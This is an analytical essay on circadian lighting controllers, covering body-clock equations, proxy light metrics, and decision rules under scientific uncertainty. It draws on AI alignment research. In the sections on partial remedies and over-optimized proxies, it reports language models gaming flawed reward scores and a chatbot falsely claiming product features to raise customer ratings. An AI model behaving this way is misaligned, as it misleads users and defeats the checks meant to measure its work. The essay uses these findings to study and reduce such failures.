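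Now suppose that the residents have read about blue light and expect any white light to worsen their sleep by three points. The controller could give them a white light with little melanopic content, which has a comfort of 7 and doesn't harm their sleep. They can't see that it is harmless, so they rate it 4. An amber light that is poor for reading has a comfort of 5, and they rate it 5 because it looks safe. The controller learns to choose amber, and the residents lose two points of true value through overjustification.

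### Partial remedies

One remedy is to account for what people can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning system a correct model of the person's beliefs, it found the best behavior in three of four test cases where standard training had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that even a perfect model of beliefs can leave the person's values undetermined. Metamers illustrate why. If two lights look and feel the same, and a resident believes the same things after each, her ratings can reveal at most their average value to her, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and more ratings would not show which is better for her.

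*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that when people simply see less than the system does, the model that learns from their judgments should be trained only on what they saw. A resident's high rating would then count in favor of a pleasant room rather than a light spectrum she knew nothing about. The controller would still need another way to predict how she will sleep.

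Another remedy is to ask occupants later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a language model simulating the customers. When the customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but made their purchases worse, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two products had a feature neither had. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the advice, both their satisfaction and their real benefit rose.

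A lighting controller could likewise collect residents' ratings in the morning, ideally alongside a record of their sleep. Because so much else affects sleep, it would need many nights of data to isolate the effect of the lamps. Simulating the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did, is less promising for lighting. Whether a product has the advertised feature can be checked in a simulated shop, but simulating a night's sleep would require a model of the body clock, so residents would be judging the light by the theory in dispute.

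### Consent to a change that people can't see

The volunteers in Blume's experiment gave written consent, passed a health screening and received 450 Swiss francs. An ethics committee had approved the study, and volunteers could withdraw. An office worker may spend years under lamps that do much the same thing without being told. Because she can't detect the change, her silence isn't evidence that she consents to it.

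Occupants should at least know that the spectrum changes, when and why it does, and how uncertain the benefit is. A building manager could reply that occupants don't sign consent forms for ventilation either, and that every lamp has some biological effect, so no neutral setting exists. This is a fair argument against requiring a research protocol for every light fitting. It is weaker when the system deliberately alters people's physiology on contested evidence, and weaker still when the employer benefits from their alertness while their sleep may suffer.

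Telling people which lighting they are under may alter their ratings, but a trial can avoid this without being kept secret. Gagné and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study but not which room was which. A building could similarly announce a trial of several lighting schedules, let people opt out, and reveal afterwards which schedule ran on which days.

In the Society of Light and Lighting's position statement, Ticleanu writes that design should make healthier light easier to get without imposing it on occupants. He recommends evidence-based defaults, with controls for brightness, spectrum and timing. An ordinary dimmer would not be enough, because a worker who dims the lamps could still be under a spectrum that changes through the day. She needs a way to switch to a fixed, conventional light.

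In shared rooms, one person's choice of lighting affects everyone nearby. Ticleanu rejects both rigid central schedules and unlimited adjustment, and lists how much personal control to allow as an open research question. Local lamps would reduce the conflict, since one person could dim the lamp at her own desk without darkening her neighbor's.

Personal control also lets occupants supply information that no light sensor can. An occupant may know that she starts night shifts on Friday, that bright light triggers her migraines, or that she would rather finish a report tonight than sleep well. A controller should act on her request at once but be slower to learn from it. If she dims the lights one morning because of a migraine, the controller should not treat that as evidence that dim mornings are good for her body clock.

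## Controllers that have been built, and how optimizing one metric can fail

Engineers have designed several controllers that calculate the state of an occupant's body clock, but most have run only on simulated people. The Lausanne office system, which researchers tested with hormone samples, is a rare exception.

### A body clock in equations

The personalized office controller of Papatsimpa and Linnartz is described in enough detail to follow step by step. It relies on the Jewett-Forger-Kronauer model, which treats the clock as an oscillator with two changing quantities, x and y. Plotted against each other, they trace a loop about once a day. The position on the loop is the person's circadian phase, and the size of the loop is the strength, or amplitude, of the rhythm. With time in hours, the equations are:

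dx/dt = (π/12) × [y + μ(x/3 + 4x³/3 − 256x⁷/105) + B]

dy/dt = (π/12) × {qBy − [(24 ÷ 0.99729τ)² + kB] x}

Here τ is the clock's own period, 24.2 hours on average. The term with μ (0.13) slowly returns the loop to its normal size after a disturbance, and q and k are constants. B is the push from light. In darkness B is zero, and the clock runs at its own pace. Light enters through three more equations:

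B = Gα(1 − n)(1 − bx)(1 − by)

α = 0.1 × √(I ÷ 9,500) × I ÷ (I + 100)

dn/dt = 60 × [α(1 − n) − βn]

I is the illuminance in lux, and α is the rate at which light activates receptors. n is the fraction of receptors already in use, so 1 − n is the fraction ready to respond. Used receptors recover at rate β (0.007 per minute). The two brackets with b (0.4) make the clock more sensitive at some phases than at others, and G (37) sets the overall scale.

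In these equations, the response flattens in bright light. Under steady light, ignoring the effect of phase, the push settles at 42% of its maximum at 100 lux, 73% at 500 lux and 81% at 1,000 lux. Doubling the light from 500 to 1,000 lux adds only about a tenth to the push. The model also responds most strongly when light first comes on, which fits Zeitzer's argument that the clock does the same. After a long period of darkness, the initial push at 500 lux is nearly four times the level it later settles to.

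A separate model, by Phillips and Robinson, uses the clock's state to predict when a person sleeps and wakes. It simulates two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one promoting sleep and the other promoting waking. The clock and the pressure to sleep both act on the sleep-promoting group. The simulated person wakes when the wake-promoting group's firing rate rises above one per second.

### What the controller minimizes

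Written as a formula, Papatsimpa and Linnartz's objective is:

minimize |natural waking time − alarm time|

Two limits apply. The energy used, which rises in a straight line with the dimming level, must stay within a budget, and the worker must find the light acceptable. Satisfaction with an illuminance I follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale:

U = exp[−(ln I − ln ξ)² ÷ 2σ²]

In the simulations, the worker's favorite level, ξ, is 500 lux, and their tolerance, σ, is 0.7. The controller may use any level with a satisfaction of at least 0.7, which works out to about 280 to 900 lux.

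Light at nine in the morning doesn't affect waking until the next day, so no simple formula gives the best schedule. The software first sets every hour to the dimmest acceptable level. It then tries a small increase in each hour in turn, runs the model forward to the next waking, and keeps the increase that helped most. It repeats this until the energy budget runs out or the gap stops shrinking. The search could miss a better schedule that requires changing several hours at once.

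Papatsimpa and Linnartz simulated four employees with a 7:30 alarm for ten days, adjusting the lamps between 8:00 and 19:00. In the table, 100% is the energy used by constant lighting at 500 lux.

| Simulated employee | Natural waking moves earlier by | Lighting energy |
|---|---|---|
| Near a window, bright evenings | about 15 minutes | 130% |
| Far from a window, bright evenings | about 38 minutes | 129% |
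| Dim days, dim evenings | about 12 minutes | 90% |
| Far from a window, bright evenings, 24.5-hour clock | about 45 minutes | 133% |

Only the employee with dim evenings ended up waking naturally at the alarm time. For the two who sat far from a window and had bright evenings, most of the change in waking time depended on extra electricity. With the budget held at 100%, their waking times moved by only 12 and 15 minutes.

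Evening light at home limited what the office lighting could achieve. When the employee near the window also cut evening light by 30%, the predicted shift rose from 15 minutes to 40. An office controller can't make that change, so in this model some of the most useful advice it could give would be about lamps at home.

### The afternoon peak

All four schedules are bright in the early morning and dimmer around midday, when light moves the simulated clock less. They brighten again in the afternoon. For the employee with the slower clock, the afternoon peak comes at 15:00, an hour later than for the colleague with the same light exposure. The afternoon peak is smaller for the employee with dim evenings.

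The morning peak agrees with the phase response curve, but the afternoon peak is harder to justify. Papatsimpa and Linnartz relate it to a change in the clock's amplitude that protects against the delaying effect of evening light. They call this change an increase in one passage and a reduction in their conclusions. They hesitate to claim that it explains experiments in which earlier light reduced the effect of later light, and recommend further study. The Lausanne controller instead provided less light toward evening.

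This kind of search uses any feature of the model that improves the score, even one that nobody has tested. The clock model has done well against data from laboratories and daily life, which is good evidence for its predictions under ordinary patterns of light. That evidence may not extend to the afternoon peak, which the software selected because the model responds to it. Papatsimpa and Linnartz had not yet validated the controller on people.

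### Lux as a third metric

The controller uses neither melanopic EDI nor circadian stimulus, because it inherits plain lux from the clock model.

By Lowry's ratios, 500 lux at the eye has a melanopic EDI of 190 lx from a 3,000 K LED and 310 lx from a 4,000 K LED. The controller would give offices lit by these two lamps the same schedule and predict the same waking time. Daylight at 500 lux has a melanopic EDI of about 500 lx, but the controller would treat it as equivalent to either lamp, so it probably understates the advantage of a desk by the window.

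Using lux in place of melanopic EDI does less harm when one lamp with a fixed spectrum provides all the light. The two measures are then proportional, so the model misjudges only the scale. If the lamp's color is adjustable, the ratio between them can change. Software that maximized "circadian" light, as measured in lux, within an energy limit would then tend toward greenish light, which gives the most lux per watt but stimulates melanopsin only weakly.

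The controller's equations also use a single illuminance for both the worker's preference, which applies to light on the desk, and the clock model, which takes light at the eye as its input. Elsewhere in the paper, 1,100 lux on the desk corresponds to about 550 lux at the eye. At that ratio, a building that fed desk readings straight into the model would overstate the light reaching the clock by a factor of about two.

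### Fitting the clock to one person

In 2021 the same researchers, Papatsimpa and Linnartz, published a version that estimates each person's clock from a wristband. Their method, which they call "digital siblings" in *Personalized Circadian Light*, is a particle filter. The software simulates many copies of the user, each with a slightly different clock period and a slightly different guess at the light the user received. It compares the copies' waking times with the real one, discards the copies that fit badly, and replaces them with variations on those that fit well.

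Fifteen people wore the wristbands for a week. Their estimated clock periods averaged 24.12 hours with a standard deviation of 0.21, which matches the spread that clinical studies find. However, the researchers tested the resulting light schedule only in simulation and present results for one participant. He usually woke at about 8:30 and would have an alarm at 7:30. The model predicted that brighter light at home in the morning and dimmer light in the late evening would move his sleep about 48 minutes earlier by the seventh day.

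This version also takes its light input in lux. It weighs the waking-time gap against discomfort, and it requires an estimate of how much light the person likes at each hour. For the simulation, the researchers used the average light he had received at that hour before the intervention. This treats his bright evenings as a preference, though they may be only a habit and are also the cause of his late sleep. Papatsimpa and Linnartz acknowledge the related problem that people tend to adjust the lights only when they are dissatisfied.

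### All-or-nothing light for jet lag

Other engineers have looked for the fastest way to reset a circadian clock after a flight. In *Rapid Circadian Entrainment in Models of Circadian Genes Regulation*, Yin, Julius and Wen (2019) minimized recovery time in models of the genes that drive the clocks of mammals, fruit flies and a bread mold. In the mammalian cases they show, the best light was always at either its maximum or its minimum, which control engineers call a bang-bang solution. Because light enters these equations linearly, more light at any moment either speeds recovery or slows it, so the fastest schedule never uses an intermediate level.

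The answer also depended on the search's starting guess. For an 11-hour shift, one guess led to a recovery time of 154 hours and another to 164. Wilson (2021), in *Optimal Control of Oscillation Timing and Entrainment Using Large Magnitude Inputs*, simplified clock models in a way that keeps them accurate under strong light, and found stimuli that shifted the simulated clocks much further than earlier methods did. Neither study involved people. The gene models treat light as an abstract quantity between a minimum and a maximum, so a designer would still have to choose a metric before using the result in a room.

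Papatsimpa and Linnartz note that without the limits on energy and preference, their own controller would also go to extremes, running the lamps at full brightness for most of the working day and then switching abruptly to darkness once light began to delay the body clock. The schedules look reasonable because of these two limits. The controller would not have protected anything the designers had left out of both the objective and the limits.

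### Controllers that learn

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to control lamps with several LED colors. *Reinforcement learning control of multi-spectral LED systems for rendering optimal lighting performance* (Wang and Dong, 2024) applies it to indoor lighting. An earlier project at the Technical University of Darmstadt, described by HKHLR, a computing network in the German state of Hesse, used it to adjust the channels of such a lamp to meet targets for eight light metrics, including brightness and color. Because the project worked with a dataset of channel settings, it scored results by their closeness to the target values and did not test the lighting on people.

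*BitRL-Light* (Gupta and Haider, 2025), a system for homes, is closer to a consumer product. It combines a small language model with reinforcement learning on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The reward combines energy use, comfort and "circadian alignment", and the system also learns from users' overrides. Gupta and Haider report energy savings of 32% compared with rule-based control and 95% user satisfaction. Neither figure measures sleep or circadian phase, and the metamer experiments showed that people can be satisfied with light that is changing their melatonin. The abstract doesn't name the light metric behind the circadian part of the reward.

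Circadian goals are still unusual in research on building control. Mohsenpour and Xing (2026), in *Hybrid reinforcement learning for occupant-centric building control*, reviewed more than seventy papers on heating, ventilation, lighting and windows. The outcomes they compare are energy efficiency, thermal comfort and air quality. They treat the move from simulation to real buildings as an unsolved challenge.

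### What happens to things the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result about objectives that omit some of what a person values. They describe the world by L attributes, each of which the person wants more of. A machine receives a proxy objective that covers only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

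They first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could trade a little of it for more of an attribute the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

This is harmful under compactness, a condition that the main theorem adds. Without that condition, it might be harmless if the omitted attributes hardly mattered. Compactness means, roughly, that a change that goes far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy, optimization eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the paper's example, a website recommends content using ad revenue and the quality of engagement, and ignores diversity and community wellbeing.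 Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers measure.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem explains less than it seems to. It requires the floors to be low, which they may not be in practice. Compactness also rules out any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of two goods, x and y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who started with 3 of each loses value, because the total falls from 6 to 4.25. For someone who started with 2 of each, Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us", because the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

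Neth proposes a simpler condition. Optimizing a proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if the proxy omits some feature and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

This condition suits lighting better than the original theorem does, because a lamp has a maximum output and an office controller therefore can't make things arbitrarily bad. But a controller that maximizes melanopic EDI alone, ignoring how natural colors look, could make skin look gray and food look spoiled. Such an office would probably be worse than an ordinary one, given how small the measured daytime benefits of light are. The starting point also matters. A controller that raises melanopic EDI without regard to anything else might still leave people better off in a gloomy basement, but there is much more to lose in a pleasant room with large windows.

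### Raising the score without changing the color

A controller with several LED colors can raise melanopic EDI without a visible change by turning up a blue channel that peaks at about 470 nanometers and adjusting the others to compensate. In *Optimising metameric spectra for integrative lighting to modulate the circadian system*, Babak Zandi and colleagues calculated 490,068 spectra to find the limits of this technique. They held illuminance at 250 lux and required a good score for color fidelity, a measure similar to the color rendering index. The table shows the widest range of melanopic EDI they found at a single color.

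| Lamp | Range with fidelity of at least 85 | Range with fidelity of at least 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 LED channels | 60 lx | 35 lx |
| 8 LED channels | 73 lx | 43 lx |
| 11 LED channels | 75 lx | 48 lx |

Adding channels beyond eight helps little. The range of melanopic EDI is widest in very cool light, but the largest proportional change is in warmer white. At about 3,450 K, an eight-channel lamp can raise melanopic EDI from 115 to 165 lx, a 43% increase, without visibly changing the light's color or brightness. That is a larger proportional increase than the Lausanne controller achieved at the desk.

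Color fidelity is the main limit on this range. An earlier simulation that Zandi and colleagues cite found that melanopic stimulation could vary by up to 65% for light of a single color. The lights that Souman and colleagues used to eliminate melatonin suppression had a much wider range than those in the table, but their color rendering index was below 80, which is too low for ordinary interiors. An optimizer that maximizes melanopic EDI without accounting for color fidelity will therefore reduce color fidelity first.

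Suppose the controller must deliver a melanopic EDI of 250 lx in the 3,450 K light at the lowest electricity cost. The least melanopic spectrum would need about 540 lux at the eye, and the most melanopic about 380. If all the channels are equally efficient, the controller will always choose the most melanopic spectrum, because it uses about 30% less electricity than the least melanopic one. Occupants would have little reason to complain, because the color stays the same.

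The extreme spectra that an optimizer selects also have the least evidence behind them. Khanh and colleagues found that melanopic EDI and CLA 2.0 agree closely across 884 spectra, but those spectra weren't chosen to maximize either metric. Maximizing one metric favors unusual spectra, for which the two formulas may disagree and a high score may come from errors in one formula as well as from a real effect.

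Optimizing circadian stimulus (CS) also has problems. Zandi and colleagues cite a six-channel lamp that varied CS from 0.20 to 0.41 at 3,700 K, which by the CS formula is about a threefold change in circadian light (CLA). But the CLA formula switches equations at almost exactly 3,700 K, so part of the range may come from that switch.

A real office fixture shows how the switch could keep a controller from reaching a higher CS. Safranek, Collier and colleagues (2020), in *Energy impact of human health and wellness lighting recommendations*, measured a lamp that blends two types of LED. At 100 lux, the warm setting (2,700 K) had a CS of 0.11, the middle one (3,800 K) 0.09 and the cool one (6,200 K) 0.16. The equivalent melanopic lux rose from 44 to 66 to 92. A controller that started at the warm end and accepted only changes that raised CS could stay there, because CS dips before it rises toward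 the cool end. These CS values come from the older formula, and the dip is much smaller in the revised one.

### Energy and glare

Electricity use is the easiest to measure of the drawbacks that a single circadian metric omits. Safranek and colleagues simulated a 40-desk office with no daylight and compared circadian recommendations with the ordinary American recommendation of 300 lux on the desk. Lighting at half output met the 300-lux recommendation and used 2,591 kilowatt-hours a year. Full output all day used 5,183 kilowatt-hours. Limiting full output to four hours a day reduced this to 3,402 kilowatt-hours, which was still 31% more than lighting at half output. Across their office and classroom simulations, they estimated that meeting circadian recommendations would raise lighting energy use by 10% to 100%.

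The most demanding recommendation was 240 equivalent melanopic lux at every seat. Only one of the 27 office simulations met it, with the coolest light, full output and white desks. In that simulation, the desks received 812 lux on average, and the average at the eye was 382 equivalent melanopic lux. Most seats received far more light than recommended so that the worst-lit seat would get enough.

Daylight could reduce the energy required. Safranek, Abboushi and Davis added daylight to the analysis in *Energy Impacts of Human Health and Wellness Recommendations* (2022), and a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report (2023) covers design strategies for offices.

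An objective that includes energy can still produce a bad result. The Lighting Research Center's *Lighting for Health and Energy Savings* gives designers two goals, providing a CS of 0.3 at the eye during the day and maximizing the ratio of CS to lighting energy. A controller programmed to maximize only the ratio would leave the room dim. If power is proportional to light output, the CS formula gives the highest ratio at a circadian light level of about 45, where CS is less than 0.07. The 0.3 target prevents this, but only if the programmer includes it in the software.

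Glare is harder to handle because melanopic EDI and CS are both based on light reaching the eye, so a lamp that causes glare by shining into people's faces scores better than one that lights the desk. Tabbah, Johansson and Aries (2025), in *Evaluating Visual and Beyond-Vision Light Effects and Energy Consumption*, simulated a small Swedish office in four seasons, with eight window sizes and several lamps. Larger windows or more melanopic lamps alone did not give good results throughout the room. Lamps aimed at the walls did better because they increased the light reaching the eye and reduced glare. A controller that can adjust only the brightness and color of ceiling panels could not redirect light to the walls.

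### Over-optimized proxies in language models

Training a language model to maximize a flawed score can eventually make its answers worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions by maximizing a score based on written grading criteria. A separate, more trustworthy score rose to 31.2% and then declined, while the training score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the more trustworthy score fell 22 points from its peak.

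Sometimes there is no early improvement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training on legal reasoning reduced accuracy from the first checkpoints onward, and accuracy ended 43 percentage points lower. The answers grew longer and cited more sources, so they looked more like a lawyer's work as they became less reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder case. A model earned separate points for searching, citing and formatting, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stayed high. Allowing longer answers did not fix the problem, which the developers traced to how the points were awarded.

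According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the gap between proxy and true quality grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the scoring model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the last.

However, optimizing an inaccurate metric can be harmless if the metric still ranks the options correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. Likewise, maximizing equivalent melanopic lux selects the same lamp setting as maximizing melanopic EDI. The choice between melanopic EDI and CS matters more, because they can rank settings differently.

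Lighting is easier than language in two respects. First, melanopic EDI and CS are fixed formulas, so an engineer can calculate both for any spectrum before installing the lamp and see where they disagree. Much of the language research uses trained scoring models, whose errors can turn up anywhere among a practically endless variety of answers. Second, the range of actions is small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* lists several proposals to make misspecified objectives safer by limiting the power of optimization, and in a building the lamps impose such a limit anyway. Once a controller has found the highest-scoring spectrum that its channels can produce, a more powerful optimizer can't raise the score.

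This advantage is weaker for a controller that learns its reward from users' overrides, as Gupta and Haider's does, because part of its objective is a learned estimate of what people like. Nobody can find the errors in that estimate by reading a formula.

A decline would also be harder to detect in lighting than in language. The researchers who trained these models discovered it because they had correct answers or a better score to check against. A lighting controller has no such check during the day. Its log would show a melanopic EDI of 250 lx whether the light was helping, doing nothing or making people sleep worse. Comparing logs from different buildings would not reveal an error in the formula either, because the formula is fixed and the error would be the same in every building that ran the software.

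## Decision rules for a controller whose objective is disputed

A lighting controller has to set the lamps for the next hour while the science is unsettled, so it needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Logging a value of 250 lx doesn't test whether the formula used to calculate it is right. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) treats alignment in general as a choice of policy under uncertainty rather than prediction alone. The distinction matters in an office because two designers can agree on how likely each theory of daytime light is and still choose different lamps.

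### One office, three hypotheses

This example and its numbers are invented. A controller can run an office's lamps at one of three settings. Setting A is ordinary light, B delivers a melanopic EDI of 250 lx at the eye, and C delivers 1,000 lx. The electricity use and glare from the extra light reduce wellbeing by 1 unit at B and 4 units at C.

If a moderate threshold is enough, B and C each bring 6 units of benefit before costs. If more light is always better, B brings 3 and C brings 9. If daytime electric light does nothing, only the costs remain. The table shows the net benefits and how each setting scores under three common decision rules.

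| | A: ordinary | B: 250 lx | C: 1,000 lx |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate threshold is enough | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| More light is better | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Daytime electric light does nothing | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Average, with equal credences | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| Worst case | **0** | −1 | −4 |
| Largest regret | 5 | **3** | 4 |

Credence is the probability the decision-maker assigns to a hypothesis. Regret is how far a setting falls short of the best one available under the hypothesis that turns out to be true. For example, if more light is better, setting B yields 2 units instead of 5, a regret of 3.

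### Averaging over the hypotheses

The expected value of a setting is its average net benefit, weighted by credence:

expected value = Σ credence in hypothesis × net benefit under that hypothesis

With equal credences, B has the highest average, at 2. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in "more light is better" and 0.2 in each of the others gets 2.0 for B and 2.6 for C, and so chooses C.

People with quite different credences can all choose B. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows the right credences, so a designer who already wants to sell bright lamps can pick the ones that justify them. C beats B only when the credence in "more light is better" exceeds one half, however the rest is divided. Ordinary light is the best choice only when the credence that daytime light does nothing is high, about 78% if the rest is split equally. Those who want C therefore have to defend the single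 claim that more light is better, which is hard because the daytime experiments found no clear relationship between dose and alertness.

An averaging controller also discards the uncertainty once it has computed the averages. It behaves exactly as it would if the three settings were known to be worth 0, 2 and 1. Uncertainty about the objective changes its behavior only if it can learn something before or while it acts.

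### Worst cases and regrets

The maximin rule chooses the setting with the best worst case, which here is ordinary light. It needs no credences, so it is attractive when specialists can't agree on any. But a hypothesis that almost nobody believes can determine the choice. The controller would stay at ordinary light even if the chance that daytime light does nothing were one in a thousand.

Maximin's choice also depends on the zero point. The table measures everything against ordinary light. If the designer measures against B instead, by subtracting B's value from every entry in each row, the worst cases become −5 for A, −3 for C and 0 for B, so maximin now chooses B. If the designer measures against C, it chooses C. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in cautious robots. If one action is the zero point, a worst-case planner will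 take it unless some other action is better under every hypothesis.

The table's zeros therefore depend on an unstated factual assumption, that people under ordinary light are equally well off whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks dim offices slowly damage health would reject it. A defender of maximin can reply that caution is appropriate for irreversible harm and for people who can't leave the room. That is a good reason to use maximin in a hospital ward. In this office, the worst that can happen is some glare and a larger electricity bill, so maximin would prevent little harm.

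*Quantile Maximization* places maximin at one end of a family of rules. Each rule judges an action by one point in its range of possible results, from the lowest to the highest. With equal credences, the median result is 2 for both B and C, so the median rule ranks them equally without accounting for C's much larger potential loss.

Minimizing the largest regret avoids the problem with the zero point, because adding the same amount to every entry in a row leaves the regrets unchanged. The rule picks B, whose largest regret is 3. This fits a common intuition about hedging, since B is never far from the best choice.

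The weakness of minimax regret is that adding a setting nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the manufacturer adds setting D, at 2,500 lx, with net benefits of −3, 8 and −9 on the three hypotheses. D is a poor gamble, with a largest regret of 9. But it raises the best available result to 8 if more light is better, which doubles B's largest regret from 3 to 6. C's stays at 4, so the rule switches from B to C. Maximizing expected value would still select B.

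A designer can reduce arbitrariness by fixing the list of realistic settings before she calculates anything. Some will remain because the list depends on which lamps the building happens to have.

### When the hypotheses use different scales

All the numbers in the table are in one unit, which real research doesn't provide. A scientist who believes in a moderate threshold may be thinking of reaction times, while one who believes that more light is better may be thinking of depression and early death. If the benefits the second scientist has in mind deserve three times the weight, the middle row becomes 0, 6 and 15. With equal credences, the averages are then 3.33 for B and 4.33 for C, so maximizing expected value now favors C even though the credences haven't changed. Minimizing the largest regret also now favors C, because B's largest regret rises to 9.

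Philosophers know this problem from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. One theory may count only happiness and another only rights, with no exchange rate between them. Several proposals rescale the theories so that none dominates merely because its numbers are large:

- The Borda rule, borrowed from voting, ignores the sizes altogether and gives an option one point for each option it beats.
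- Ted Lockhart's principle of equity gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options.
- Variance normalization gives every theory the same variance, a measure of how spread out its values are across the options.

With equal credences, all three choose B in the office, and tripling the middle row does not change their choice. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, argues for variance and against the Borda rule and Lockhart's principle.

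For lighting, however, rescaling can discard the most important information. Suppose that efficient, glare-free lamps cut the costs of B and C to 0.01 and 0.04 units. If daytime light does nothing, the choice hardly matters. If more light is better, C is worth about 6 units more than B. C now has a much higher expected value than B, 4.96 against 2.99. But equalizing the ranges makes the trivial differences in the "does nothing" row count as much as the large ones elsewhere, and so selects B, as does equalizing the variances.

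Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a different problem for the Borda rule, variance normalization, and the policy of following whichever theory one finds most likely. Over a sequence of choices, these rules can prescribe choices that have lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person takes seriously.

A controller that makes a fresh decision several times a day could have a similar problem. Suppose it considers a brighter setting in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. Each time, two of three equally likely hypotheses predict a gain of 1 and the other predicts a loss of 3, and a different hypothesis predicts the loss each time. If the controller rescales the hypotheses separately for each decision, the two that favor brightening outweigh the third, so it brightens the room all three times. Every hypothesis then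 gives a total of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so whichever is true, the controller has done worse than if it had left the lamps alone. In this case it would avoid the loss by rescaling once for whole-day schedules. The chapter on variance voting discusses a version of this choice between normalizing within the decision at hand and normalizing across all possible decisions.

The analogy with moral theories is also imperfect because the three lighting hypotheses make different predictions about the same people without changing what wellbeing means for them. A designer should therefore try to express all the predictions in common terms, such as hours of good sleep or days of low mood, even if the estimates are rough. If the stakes are much larger under one hypothesis, the calculation should reflect that.

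Rescaling is better justified when the dispute is about what matters. No experiment will show how much alertness this afternoon is worth an hour of sleep tonight. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that single utility functions cause problems when a system must pursue several independent objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. In an office, the people who will lose the sleep can at least say whether they would prefer the sleep or the alertness.

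### Acting only where the metrics agree

A controller could avoid some of these judgments by making only changes that count as improvements on every serious metric. For a lamp with a fixed spectrum, raising the output increases both melanopic EDI and circadian stimulus (CS), so the rule allows it by day. Changing the spectrum may improve one metric and worsen another. In the two-LED office fixture that Safranek and colleagues measured, moving from the warm setting to the middle one raised equivalent melanopic lux but lowered CS. The rule would forbid that step but allow a direct move from warm to cool, which raised both.

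Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a comparable situation in a simulated grid world, where a robot had two sensors for recognizing its target. The sensors always agreed in the terrain where the designer tested the robot, but in new terrain one sensor identified some squares as the target while the other identified them as grass. A robot that took its instructions literally went to those squares, while a more cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognized. Similarly, the metrics agree closely on ordinary white lamps but may disagree on the unusual spectra that an optimizer finds.

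Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they share sources of error, as these do. Both are based mostly on nighttime melatonin experiments, and neither accounts for the time of day, so both could give a high score to bright morning light that would shift a jet-lagged worker's body clock in the wrong direction. The test also can't choose between B and C in the invented office, where both metrics rise at every step and the dispute is about whether the rise does any good. It works better as a filter on a controller's spectra than as a complete rule, and it is still useful because it takes almost no effort to run.

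### Limits in place of maximization

A controller can keep several quantities within limits instead of maximizing a score. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) lists related techniques from AI research, including explicit constraints, penalties for side effects and lexicographic priorities, which rank objectives so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. For an office, the order might be safe vision, then comfort, then the body clock. A strict order avoids having to decide how many units of glare equal one unit of sleep.

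In the invented office, the rule "deliver at least 250 lx as cheaply as possible" selects B, and raising the minimum to 500 lx selects C. The whole scientific judgment is therefore in the limit, which can make that judgment look more settled than it is. The controller also still optimizes within its limits. If it minimizes electricity above a melanopic floor, it will pick the most melanopic spectrum it can produce unless another limit stops it. A designer needs a limit for each thing she wants to protect, and she may forget one.

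Limits cap the damage when the numbers are wrong. If light turns out to do nothing, the office loses 1 unit with a floor of 250 lx and 4 units with a controller that maximizes light.

#### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which weakens optimization in a different way, without requiring the designer to list everything that could go wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the system starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by its objective and picks one at random from the top few percent.

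Suppose a controller has records of 1,000 lighting schedules that people have used in similar offices. It scores each with its disputed metric and draws one from the top 100. Suppose also that one of the 1,000 is harmful in a way the metric misses. A person choosing at random from the records would pick it one time in 1,000. The quantilizer picks it at most one time in 100, even if the metric ranks it first. A maximizer would pick it every time. The general bound follows from the same arithmetic:

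chance of an action ≤ its chance in the ordinary distribution ÷ fraction kept

Keeping the top tenth therefore multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most ten, and keeping the top hundredth by at most a hundred.

The bound applies to a single choice. If the controller draws a new schedule on each of 250 working days, the chance of drawing the harmful one at least once can rise to about 92%. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. How serious this is depends on the harm. One bad day of office light is tolerable, so an occasional unlucky draw may not matter. But daily draws would make people's light irregular, which is a poor way to set a body clock. Drawing one schedule and keeping it for a season avoids the irregularity but risks leaving people under a bad schedule for the whole season.

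*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution should come from. It also warns that adjusting the fraction kept seems to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Lighting has an unusually good source for the distribution, since buildings have used electric light for over a century and their ordinary schedules are well known. That source is less reassuring if ordinary offices are too dim, because a quantilizer that learned only from dim offices could never discover that 1,000 lx was better.

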